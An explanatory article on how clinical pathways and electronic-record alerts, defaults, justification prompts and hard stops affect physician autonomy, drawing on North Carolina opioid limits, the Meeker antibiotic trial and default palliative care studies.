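# Required justification and optional recommendations in clinical pathways, and their effect on physician autonomy

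## Degrees of control between a suggestion and a rule

A clinical pathway is a local, step-by-step plan of care for a defined group of patients, such as adults who come to an emergency department with chest pain. It is usually based on a guideline, a set of recommendations for a condition that a professional society or public agency publishes after reviewing the evidence. The pathway turns these general recommendations into the tests, doses and timings that one hospital can deliver. Many hospitals build the pathway into the electronic record, where it becomes a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician a recommendation or warning about a particular patient. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018) also counts alerts, order sets for particular conditions, documentation templates and diagnostic aids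 as clinical decision support.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia intends its pathways to fit 80% of the population they address, according to *About the Clinical Pathways Program*. Clinicians remain responsible for choosing the right pathway and for using it only as far as it serves the individual child. Pathways don't cover every patient, largely because a plan has to assume a fairly typical one. Each extra branch for a rare combination of illnesses makes the plan longer and harder to use, often without good evidence for what the branch should contain. An adherence rate (the share of decisions that follow the pathway) of 100% is therefore a bad sign, because if the pathway really fits four patients in five, some patients are getting a plan that was not designed for them.

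Some departures, meaning decisions not to follow the pathway or recommendation, are therefore expected. A departure made against an alert is called an override. Hospitals, insurers and physicians disagree about how easy departing should be. The answer largely determines how much autonomy physicians keep, if autonomy means both the authority to decide on a patient's care by their own judgement and the practical ability to use that authority.

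### One prescription under six arrangements

Suppose a woman has broken her wrist and has never taken opioids. The recommendation is to prescribe no more than five days of opioid tablets. The emergency doctor would prefer seven, because the patient lives far away and will not see a surgeon for a week.

This example applies a real recommendation to an invented patient. North Carolina's STOP Act of 2017 limits a first opioid prescription to five days for acute pain and seven days after surgery. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about how the limits were put into practice. The law did not specify how anyone should monitor or enforce the limits, so hospitals devised their own ways of presenting them to prescribers, ranging from a web link to a blocked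 order. If we set aside the legal duty and treat the five-day limit as a hospital's advice, the hospital can deliver it in six ways, which run roughly from the least control to the most.

In its plainest form, an optional recommendation is advice that a clinician can ignore without giving a reason, seeking approval or facing a consequence. A record system can offer such advice simply by making the information available. In North Carolina, some systems carried a link to the state medical board's page on the Act, and others showed a passive alert, a message that requires no response. A doctor who departs from the advice types "seven" and carries on, and nobody learns of it unless someone later reads the prescription with the advice in mind.

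A default is the option that takes effect, or is already filled in, unless the clinician changes it. The order form now opens with "five days" entered, and the doctor has to delete the number to enter a different one. That takes a few seconds and notifies no one. One prescriber told Blackburn and colleagues that they routinely did this. Another, whose form opened at three days, had believed for a while that three days was the legal limit, and learned during the interview that it was five. A default is easy to change, but some clinicians mistake it for a rule and so don't think of changing it.

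A soft stop is an alert that interrupts the clinician but can be dismissed. For example, a box appears when an order exceeds five days, and the doctor clicks to dismiss it and the order goes through. The software may log the click, but it doesn't notify a colleague, so in most hospitals only someone who searches the alert data will see the departure from the pathway.

Under required justification, a doctor who departs from the pathway must also record a reason, either by picking one from a menu or by typing a sentence about the distance and the surgeon's appointment. He still doesn't need anyone's approval. The reason may go into a database that nobody opens, or it may appear in the patient's record, where every later reader can see it. In trials, "accountable justification" means the version that colleagues can see.

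A hard stop takes the final say over an order away from the person placing it. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only when a third party overrides the block. If an override is possible, a doctor who wants to depart from the pathway must telephone a pharmacist or a senior colleague, who can refuse before the patient gets the tablets. If the block is absolute, the doctor cannot depart from the pathway through that order at all. One family-practice prescriber in North Carolina described a system that accepted no order outside the legal limits, and liked it because it removed the burden of remembering them.

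The last arrangement is an adherence target backed by sanctions. The doctor can prescribe seven days as freely as in the first arrangement, but someone later counts how many of his prescriptions stayed within five. A low score might bring a conversation, a lost bonus or a report to a licensing board. The people who see the score have power over his job, and they may not know about the broken wrist or the long drive that led him to prescribe more. An administrator in the North Carolina interviews described a mild form, in which the hospital monitored prescribing and gave one-to-one feedback to those who exceeded the limits. Prescribers remembered a harsher message, and one described a compulsory meeting about penalties as "definitely the stick". Blackburn and colleagues found limited evidence of enforcement, but prescribers still feared for their licences.

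The ranking is rough. A target with a trivial penalty puts less pressure on a doctor than a hard stop, but a hard stop that requires a call to a friendly pharmacist may exert less pressure than a written reason that the head of department reads aloud. Hospitals also combine these controls, so a doctor can face a default, an alert and a monthly report over the same prescription. It is then difficult to tell which one changed the doctor's decision.

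### What counts as a hard stop

Writers on alerts disagree about what counts as a hard stop. Feldman and colleagues' definition is close to that of Powers and colleagues. Their hard stop prevents the clinician from going on, or allows it only after a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist or specialist. Blackburn and colleagues use the term for any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing. Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021), a newsletter on computerised ordering, likewise counts an alert as "hard" if the clinician has to accept the advice or explain the refusal, and treats outright prevention as the extreme case. Usage varies even among the studies that Powers and colleagues reviewed. According to the trade outlet TechTarget, some of the hard stops in those studies were form fields that the clinician had to complete before continuing.

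Here "hard stop" has the narrow meaning that Powers and colleagues gave it, where the doctor needs permission to proceed and so does not make the decision, at least for that order. The looser usage also covers cases where the doctor must give a reason but still decides. For example, one North Carolina system asked prescribers whether they were complying with the Act and let them continue once they had clicked yes or no. Blackburn and colleagues class this as a hard stop. By the narrow definition it is a soft stop, though an uncomfortable one, because the click is also a statement about obeying the law.

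Administrators were no more consistent in their terms, using "alerts" and "reminders" for software that in practice blocked orders. To judge a hospital's claim that its pathway is only advisory, a reader therefore needs to know what the software does when a clinician enters a different order.

### Authority on paper and freedom in practice

Each of the six arrangements can be assessed by the clinician's formal authority, meaning whether they may decide, and their practical freedom, meaning whether departing from a recommendation is easy enough to do in the middle of a shift. Even when clinicians have full formal authority, not following a recommendation can carry a heavy burden of time, effort, scrutiny and risk of penalty.

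The North Carolina law left doctors more authority than many of them used or knew of. It caps only the first prescription and sets no limit on the length of a second. So the woman with the broken wrist can lawfully have her seven days of tablets in two prescriptions, though arranging the second is a real burden for a patient who lives far away. The option also doesn't help patients whose doctors don't know about it. Two years after the Act passed, many of the prescribers whom Blackburn and colleagues interviewed were still asking how refills fitted into it.

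Designers cannot set the degree of control simply by calling a feature a suggestion or a rule. Administrators in the study mostly regarded their changes to the electronic record as support for prescribers' own decisions, and rarely as hospital policy. Some prescribers saw the same screens as policy. When a form "defaults to what the rules are", as one of them put it, the prescriber takes the pre-filled number as what the employer expects, whether or not the employer meant it that way.

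Not every clinician wants departures to be easy. Many prescribers in the interviews welcomed the restrictions in the record because the software would keep them from breaking a law whose details they had trouble remembering. But they could not adjust the order to a patient or ask a question while writing it. That trade-off may be good for a doctor who prescribes opioids twice a year to straightforward patients, but it is worse for a doctor whose patients are often unusual.

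### The individual physician and the profession

Autonomy can also belong to physicians as a group. At Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, multidisciplinary teams of clinicians write the pathways. The programme preserves differences in care that arise from the patient, but "variation from the provider is eliminated", so two physicians who see the same child should do the same thing, whatever their training or habits. Individual physicians give up some discretion, but the profession arguably gains autonomy, since clinicians set the standard and the hospital undertakes to revise it as new evidence and measurements come in.

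The five-day limit in North Carolina came from a legislature. A doctor might meet the identical box on the screen in either case, but the remedies differ. Against a pathway that colleagues wrote, a physician can bring a case to the committee and perhaps change the plan for everyone. Against a statute, the committee is powerless. And the hospital whose form opened at three days had gone further than the statute, which made its own choice part of the restriction too. When physicians object that a pathway takes away their autonomy, it is worth finding out whether they object to their colleagues, their employer or someone outside medicine, because the objection to one is not automatically an objection to the others. (How much an individual physician's autonomy is worth in the first place is a separate argument.)

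### Alert fatigue and what an override rate measures

Soft stops and menus of reasons work only if clinicians read them, and often they do not. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts unread because most are irrelevant. When clinicians develop this habit, a soft stop has no more effect than information that nobody looked up.

The best-known estimate, that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, comes from a mid-2000s literature review that drew on 17 papers about an early generation of ordering systems. Later estimates show little sign of improvement. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90%. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, O'Sullivan, Starkey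 and Pirmohamed (2025) reported a rate of 79.8%, with single studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to the rate at any particular hospital.

Prescribers may override most drug allergy alerts because many of the alerts are false positives. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined every drug allergy alert that prescribers received in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts, which averaged about 11 for each patient concerned. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded, presumably without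 serious harm. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts safely.

On that reading, prescribers were mostly right to override the software. Masud and colleagues also suggest that prescribers had stopped reading the alerts. The override rate was 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, compared with 98.9% when it was not. The two explanations can both be true, because a clinician who has correctly dismissed many alerts in a row is poorly prepared to notice one that matters.

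An override rate cannot show whether clinicians are fatigued by alerts or are choosing to reject them. An earlier study by Nanji and colleagues, reported by the trade outlet HealthExec, found that prescribers overrode about half of 157,483 alerts and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. The rate varied with the type of alert, reaching 85% for suggestions to substitute a drug on the hospital's approved list. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) point out that such variation suggests clinicians are choosing, perhaps badly, among alerts they have noticed. Similar rates for every type would be better evidence of fatigue. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. They propose measuring a lasting fall in appropriate responses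 from an established baseline, which is sensible, but nobody has yet validated this measure.

An alert may still be useful even if clinicians often override it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing after hospitals or clinics introduced alerts. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials reported this improvement, and most of the 69 studies fell short on quality. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American evidence review, found moderate-strength evidence that decision support for prescribing reduces medication errors, but low-strength evidence that it prevents harm from drugs. It also lists overdependence on alerts as an unintended consequence, which is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Some clinicians can therefore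 follow bad alerts even in a hospital where others dismiss good ones.

Requiring a reason does not by itself solve the problem. The Alabama system already required prescribers to select a reason from a list whenever they overrode an allergy alert. The most common choice, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", and physicians there told the researchers informally that colleagues who expect a false alarm often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. In practice, the requirement left prescribers almost as free as a soft stop would have.

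The way clinicians are asked for a reason seems to affect how useful their answers are. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) looked at an alert about blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times. From a menu of responses, they mostly chose ones that postponed the decision, saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some also typed comments, 98 in all, which gave more informative reasons: the patient could not tolerate the drug, another physician was in charge of the condition, or the clinician thought the recommendation was wrong. Those who maintain a pathway can act on comments like these, but they learn almost nothing from "will review chart" about whether the advice was good.

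## Written reasons for antibiotic prescriptions

The Alabama hospital required prescribers to choose a reason from a menu, which barely restrained them. Requiring clinicians to write a reason in their own words, where colleagues can read it, is more demanding. The main test of this requirement involved antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu.

Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, yet doctors often prescribe them. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) attributes about 10% of outpatient visits and 44% of outpatient antibiotic prescriptions in the United States to these infections. Patients risk side effects for no benefit, and overuse spreads resistant bacteria. Education, feedback and financial incentives had typically reduced prescribing by only about 10%.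 Persell and colleagues suspected that many prescribers already knew the guideline and would gain little from being taught it again, so they designed a trial of three other ways to influence them.

Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the trial's results in JAMA in 2016. The trial ran for 18 months in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All 248 clinicians were offered the same online lesson on the guidelines. The researchers randomised whole practices, each in its own building, so that clinicians assigned to different interventions would not work side by side. Each practice was assigned one of eight combinations of written justification, suggested alternatives and peer comparison, including one with none of them. This factorial design tests all three interventions on the same set of practices. The results are easiest to interpret if the interventions neither strengthen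 nor weaken each other, and the researchers found no significant evidence that they did.

### What appeared on the screen

The justification prompt appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic and entered a diagnosis for which guidelines advise against one, such as the common cold, acute bronchitis or influenza. It showed a short summary of the guideline. A clinician who still wanted the antibiotic ticked a box and typed a reason into a free-text field. The prompt included a warning that this reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician left the field blank, the record would instead show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the antibiotic, neither text went into the record.

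The reason was therefore not strictly compulsory. A clinician could prescribe without giving one, but this left a sentence that a colleague might read as carelessness. Clinicians who did give a reason had little to type. Jeffrey Linder, one of the investigators, described it at a conference as a "tweet-length justification", according to The Hospitalist, a trade outlet.

The alert did not appear for patients whose records listed certain chronic conditions that made the guideline less likely to apply. Physicians were therefore asked for a reason mainly in cases where they would rarely have a good one.

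Suggested alternatives were an optional recommendation. When a clinician entered a respiratory diagnosis, an alert listed non-antibiotic treatments for the symptoms and provided leaflets to print for the patient. The researchers reasoned that doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they feel pressure to send the patient home with something.

Under peer comparison, clinicians received regular emails comparing their rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescribing with that of the best-performing 10% in their region. Those with the lowest rates were told "You are a top performer". The rest were told that they were not top performers and that they were "prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics". This is similar to the adherence target described earlier, but without the sanctions.

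### How far prescribing fell

Meeker and colleagues measured the share of visits for these diagnoses at which the clinician prescribed an antibiotic.

| Arrangement | At the start | At month 18 | Change | Change relative to control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (lesson only) | 24.1% | 13.1% | −11.0 points | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −16.0 points | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
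| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −18.1 points | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −16.3 points | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

The control practices cut their prescribing nearly in half without a prompt, a list or an email. Whatever caused that fall presumably affected the other practices too, so the justification prompt would account for only part of the drop from 23.2% to 5.2%. The last column, the difference in differences, subtracts the control practices' fall from the fall in each of the other groups. For justification, that leaves about 7 percentage points, or about seven fewer unnecessary prescriptions in every 100 such visits.

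*Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, a University of Southern California news article by Hedt and Gersema, mistakenly presents the falls in prescribing from start to finish, 16 to 18 points each for justification and peer comparison, as reductions compared with the control group. The article also says that the two interventions together prevented one inappropriate prescription for every eight patients. This fits the table better, since adding 7.0 and 5.2 gives about 12 in 100, assuming the two effects add up.

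Suggested alternatives did better than control by 5.0 points, almost the same as peer comparison, although this was the only result in the table that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a reduction of 7.8 points to an increase of 0.1. It only just includes zero and also includes worthwhile reductions, so the table does not show that requiring a reason works and making a suggestion does not. The p-value of 0.66 that Meeker and colleagues reported for suggested alternatives comes from a test of whether the trend over time differed from the trend in the control practices.

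The trial also did not show that a written reason is better than a suggestion. The two estimates are 2 points apart, and their intervals overlap widely. An optional list might have most of the effect of a required reason, or very little of it.

The measure also counts an antibiotic prescription against the clinician regardless of what they wrote to justify it, unless the patient had a condition that the researchers excluded. A falling rate therefore doesn't show whether clinicians gave up only bad prescriptions or a few good ones as well.

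### Reputation, effort and conformity

Persell and colleagues expected the justification prompt to work in several ways. The alert reminds clinicians of a professional standard. The written reason lets colleagues judge the decision, so a clinician who cares about their reputation has a motive to follow the guideline. The prompt also changes the default by adding a step only when the clinician prescribes the antibiotic. A doctor near the end of a long clinic might leave it out to avoid typing.

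The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) classes accountable justification as a change in effort, although the intervention's designers put more weight on reputation. The peer comparison result gives some support to the social explanation, because the emails reduced prescribing without adding work to the order.

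If reputation is the main cause, research on how people think when they expect to explain themselves to others is relevant. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of this research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the conditions. People who have to answer for their accuracy tend to be more vigilant and to update their beliefs better. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on performance ratings, cites earlier work by Philip Tetlock in which people who had to answer for their views in an ambiguous situation thought harder and showed less bias.

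When people know what their audience wants to hear, saying it is the easier option. Tetlock's theory, as Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises it, assumes that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* found something similar outside the usual laboratory setting, in an experiment where professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

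The antibiotic prompt seems closer to the conditions that produce conformity. The clinician reads the guideline before writing a justification and can guess that most colleagues who open the record will agree with the guideline. For a cold, the pressure to conform does little harm because the accepted answer is nearly always right. But if a pathway fits only four patients in five, the same pressure would push some clinicians towards a plan they had good reason to reject.

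Jason Doctor, another of the investigators, told Hedt and Gersema that the interventions let clinicians "retain their decision-making authority". They did keep their formal authority, since nobody had to approve the antibiotic. But clinicians who departed from the guidelines had to write a short justification that colleagues could see, a small burden for one patient that recurred with every departure. A later analysis of the same trial found that peer comparison did not lower job satisfaction, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Comparing Doctors to Peers Doesn't Make Them Hate Their Jobs*. The researchers pointed out that the clinicians controlled the behaviour being measured and that their results stayed private. A justification in the patient's record is not private, so the finding may not apply to written justifications.

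### Paid volunteers and a pilot that found nothing

The clinicians in the trial were volunteers, and the researchers paid either the clinic or the clinician about $1,200 for each full-time participant. The clinicians also knew that their antibiotic prescriptions were being counted. A smaller trial by the same group suggests that taking part may itself have a large effect.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) tested the same three interventions for a year on 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, who were each paid up to $300 a month. Prescribing for diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% among all participants, but the justification prompt had no detectable effect on this rate. Even the four clinicians who received no intervention went from 7 prescriptions in 57 visits to 5 in 136.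 Among ten physicians at the same clinic who did not take part, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%.

The pilot was too small to contradict the larger trial. Its odds ratio for justification was 0.98, where 1 means no effect, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved the odds of a prescription or more than doubled them. Each of the eight combinations had only three or four clinicians. The rate had also dropped to about 5%, which left little unnecessary prescribing for a prompt to prevent.

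The non-participants are more informative because they worked in the same clinic in the same year, so a general decline in antibiotic use does not easily explain why the participants changed so much more. The lesson, the payment and the knowledge of being watched are more plausible explanations. Volunteers may also have been more willing to change, although their earlier prescribing rates did not differ significantly from the non-participants' rates. Similar factors could explain much of the 11-point fall in the main trial's control practices.

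If a hospital imposes a prompt on everyone, the effect could therefore be smaller, because reluctant clinicians are included, or larger, because staff who have had no lesson or payment may have more unnecessary prescribing left to cut.

In the pilot, suggested alternatives did better than written justification on a broader measure, antibiotic prescribing for all respiratory diagnoses, including those where an antibiotic may be right. The odds ratio was 0.72 (0.54 to 0.96) for suggested alternatives and 1.05 (0.80 to 1.39) for written justification. This is weak evidence because it is a secondary result from a small pilot, but it is another reason not to dismiss optional suggestions.

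### Relabelled diagnoses and untreated infections

A clinician can avoid a prompt that depends on the diagnosis by recording a different diagnosis. A doctor who wants to prescribe antibiotics for bronchitis could record pneumonia, and the alert would not appear. The prescription would also not be counted as inappropriate, so the clinic's figures would improve even though patients received the same drugs.

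Persell and colleagues looked for relabelling in the pilot and found no sign of it. Diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics made up 26.0% of respiratory visits in the year before the pilot and 28.7% during it, whereas widespread relabelling would have reduced the share. But that comparison pools all 28 clinicians, and only half of them faced the justification prompt. Among those 14, visits with these diagnoses fell slightly, from 558 to 532, while among the other 14 they rose from 293 to 357. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but the four clinicians with no intervention account for more than the whole rise, so chance or a change in their patients is at least as likely an explanation.

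Pressure not to prescribe could also leave a bacterial infection untreated. The pilot's researchers examined 18 cases in which a patient left without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days for a bacterial respiratory infection. Seven of these patients had received an antibiotic within a day without having to get back in touch. In three other cases, an antibiotic at the first visit would probably not have helped. In the remaining eight, about 0.3% of the visits concerned, it might have helped. None of those eight patients died or had a prolonged hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups.

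This is reassuring about common harms, but a one-clinic pilot cannot rule out rare ones. It also provides little evidence about patients with serious chronic illness, because the alerts did not appear for many of them.

### When the prompts went away

After 18 months the researchers ended the interventions and followed prescribing for another year. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. In the practices that had required a justification, the rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%. In the control practices it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, and the two rates no longer differed significantly. In the peer comparison practices the rate rose from 4.8% to 6.3% but stayed below the control rate. The starting rates in this paper differ slightly from the trial's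 final ones.

Most of the benefit of required justification disappeared within a year of the interventions ending, as its advantage over the control practices shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6. The prescribing rate with suggested alternatives rose from 7.4% to 8.8%, still 3.0 points below control. In the raw figures, the optional list therefore had a larger remaining effect than the required reason, though chance could easily explain a gap that small. The Hospitalist's conference report lists only 3,192 visits after the interventions ended, compared with 16,959 during them, but it gives the follow-up as 18 months, while the published letter gives 12.

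The rebound suggests that the prompt had not permanently changed most clinicians' habits. They may have agreed with the guideline but needed reminding when they prescribed, in which case the prompt helped them do what they already thought was right. Or they may never have agreed and complied only to avoid writing a sentence, in which case they gave up some autonomy. The follow-up does not show which explanation is correct.

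According to Hedt and Gersema, the researchers suggested that the effect of peer comparison lasted longer because it did not rely on prompts in the record, and because careful prescribing may have become part of how physicians saw themselves. Two studies of other feedback programmes lend this some support, though neither tested written reasons. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* found a moderately sustained reduction after monthly peer feedback stopped. In *Persistence of Social Norms Feedback on Postsurgery Opioid Prescribing Behavior*, surgical teams were still writing fewer opioid prescriptions above the guideline a year after feedback ended, and the effect was almost as large as before.

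In Infectious Disease News' *Durable change in antibiotic prescribing requires long-term interventions* (2017), Jason Doctor advises leaving the nudges in place because they cost little. That seems reasonable for antibiotics and colds, but the trial tested the prompts for 18 months, and a permanent prompt competes for attention with every other alert a hospital adds. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) lists reliance on volunteers and short follow-up as limitations. In the fifth year of prompts, clinicians might well type "patient request" without thinking, and the effect might well fade even with the prompt switched on.

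### Evidence beyond the first trial

There is little independent confirmation of these results. In a search that ran to September 2019, Wang and Groene found only two antibiotic studies of accountable justification, evidently the Chicago pilot and the main trial. They also describe a two-month University of Pennsylvania trial that assigned 96 primary care physicians to usual care, to an emailed list of their patients eligible for statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), or to the list plus feedback on how they compared with colleagues. Physicians who got the list had to choose whether to prescribe and give a justification. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points more with the list alone than under usual care (interval −0.8 to 13.1), and by 5.8 points more with the list and feedback (0.9 to 13.5). As with the antibiotics, the fact that only the second result was significant does not show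 that adding feedback worked better.

*Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a systematic review of primary care, reports that prompts with accountable justification led to more appropriate prescribing than prompts that suggested alternatives. That conclusion may rest partly on the Meeker trial, so it should not count as separate confirmation. Nudges of all kinds clearly improved four of the review's 12 measures of prescribing safety, and two more only under particular conditions.

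As of 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the antibiotic trial. The closest new work is *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the protocol for a randomised trial in primary care that has yet to report results. A machine-learning model flags patients at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. Clinicians see a justification prompt when they start one of these patients on an opioid after a year without one, order more than the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. Justification prompts are harder to apply well here than to antibiotics for a cold, because some patients in severe pain need a high dose, and a clinician who drops a justified prescription to avoid the prompt could leave them without adequate relief.

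## Orders placed or filled in by default

The justification prompt in the antibiotic trial added work for clinicians who departed from the recommendation, whereas a default reduces the work of following it, sometimes to nothing. Some record systems place a complete order, which goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Others fill in one field, such as the number of tablets, on an order that the clinician still has to sign. Others only tick the box next to a suggested order, which has no effect until the clinician accepts and signs it. People call all of these defaults, but only a pre-placed order goes ahead if the clinician does nothing.

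### Why defaults move decisions

Default orders influence physicians partly by changing how much work each choice takes. Palliative care relieves the symptoms and stress of a serious illness, and patients can have it alongside treatment intended to cure. According to *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), an oncologist referring someone with advanced cancer has to recognise that the patient would benefit, explain why, and place the referral in the record. If software finds the patient and places the order, most of that work disappears, and refusing the referral takes more time than accepting it.

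A pre-filled value also looks like advice. Somebody at the hospital chose it, so a busy prescriber may assume there was a good clinical reason. The North Carolina prescriber went further and mistook a three-day default for the legal limit. The assumption of a clinical reason can easily be wrong. An emergency department's order form in Memphis defaulted to 20 tablets of a common opioid, a number the hospital had originally set to make prescribing quicker, according to Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*.

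Some clinicians don't notice the default, and others mean to come back to it but forget. The order then goes ahead without a decision from anyone who knows the patient.

These explanations have different implications for autonomy. A doctor who wanted to refer a patient but never found the time loses no autonomy when the software makes the referral. A doctor who mistakes a convenient number for hospital policy is following a recommendation that nobody made. A doctor who never saw the order has not used any judgement. This is a problem for patients too, because a default that doctors don't notice will be applied to unsuitable patients as readily as suitable ones.

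### Consultations that went ahead unless cancelled

Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, tested a complete default order at 11 American hospitals. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), dementia or kidney failure. All the hospitals began with usual care, in which clinicians had to order palliative care consultations themselves. The hospitals then switched to automatic orders at different times, in a random sequence. This stepped-wedge design compares each hospital with its own past and with hospitals that have not yet switched, so a general trend towards more palliative care is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the default.

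After the switch, clinicians received an alert about the order and had up to 24 hours to cancel it, according to *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, a project summary from the PAIR Center, the University of Pennsylvania group that ran the trial. Patients and their families could also decline.

The main analysis covered the 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. Under usual care, 16.6% had a palliative care consultation, compared with 43.9% under the default. Consultations also took place sooner with the default, an average of 3.4 days after admission instead of 4.6. Clinicians cancelled the order for fewer than 10% of patients, according to *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024), written for the university's health system.

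More than nine in ten orders therefore remained in place, but fewer than half of the patients saw a specialist, so cancellations explain only a small part of the gap. Raeke suggests that the palliative care teams may have had too few staff to provide all the consultations ordered by default, since the researchers neither encouraged nor prevented hiring. Some patients presumably also declined.

The default did not change length of stay, the primary outcome. The median was 4.9 days with automatic orders and 5 days without, according to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute. The adjusted difference was −0.53%, with a confidence interval from −3.51% to 2.53%. In a planned secondary analysis, the stay was an estimated 9.6% shorter among patients who had a consultation only because of the default. Because nobody can tell which patients would have had a consultation anyway, this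 estimate depends on statistical assumptions. A 9.6% reduction for the extra 27% of patients would shorten stays overall by about 2.6%. That is within the confidence interval but is a much larger reduction than the central estimate, so the benefit is possible but far from established.

Patients in the default group were more likely to leave hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order (adjusted odds ratio 1.40) and to go on to hospice care (1.30), while deaths in hospital were similar. Raeke interprets the increase in hospice care without extra deaths as a sign of better and more patient-centred care. One would expect this result if more patients had been able to discuss what they wanted, so it supports Raeke's interpretation. But it doesn't prove it, because a count of hospice discharges doesn't measure whether those patients preferred hospice.

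The physicians kept their formal authority, because any of them could cancel the order, but they were no longer gatekeepers. The trial's grant abstract, reproduced on Grantome, describes a move from a "physician-centered, opt-in model" to one in which palliative care teams routinely approach patients and families. Under usual care, patients were unlikely to be offered palliative care if their doctor didn't think of it, whereas under the default the offer would be made unless the doctor acted to prevent it.

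### A default order with a request for a reason

Parikh and colleagues combined a default order with accountable justification at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee between November 2022 and December 2023. They randomised seven clinics to the default and eight to usual care. The 562 patients had stage III or IV lung cancer or non-colorectal cancers of the digestive system.

Every Sunday an algorithm screened the records of patients with appointments in the coming week. It scored each patient by adding up weighted points for risk factors adapted from a national palliative care guideline. It then selected patients with stage IV cancer who scored at least 1 and patients with stage III cancer who scored at least 2. Research staff checked the charts and removed patients who had died, entered hospice, already booked a palliative care visit or been scored incorrectly.

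At the default clinics, the patient's clinician received an inbox message explaining why the patient qualified. A clinician who objected could reply within 48 hours to opt the patient out and give a reason. If the clinician didn't reply, a nurse coordinator called the patient, introduced palliative care from a script and offered a visit. The ASCO Post's *How Embedding an Algorithm-Based Referral System Into Electronic Health Records* says the reason was required, whereas Parikh and colleagues write only that they asked for one.

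Clinicians opted out 31 of the 296 patients (10.5%). Their most common reasons were that the patient's symptoms or loss of function were not severe enough (12 patients), that the patient's circumstances were a barrier (7), and that it was too early (7). The coordinator made the offer to the other 265 patients, and 166 accepted. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of all patients at the default clinics had completed a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% at the control clinics.

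Patients turned down far more referrals than their doctors did. Just over a third of those who received the offer declined it, and only a few gave a reason, such as already having too many appointments. The default moved much of the decision from the oncologist to the patient, who would seldom have received an offer under usual care.

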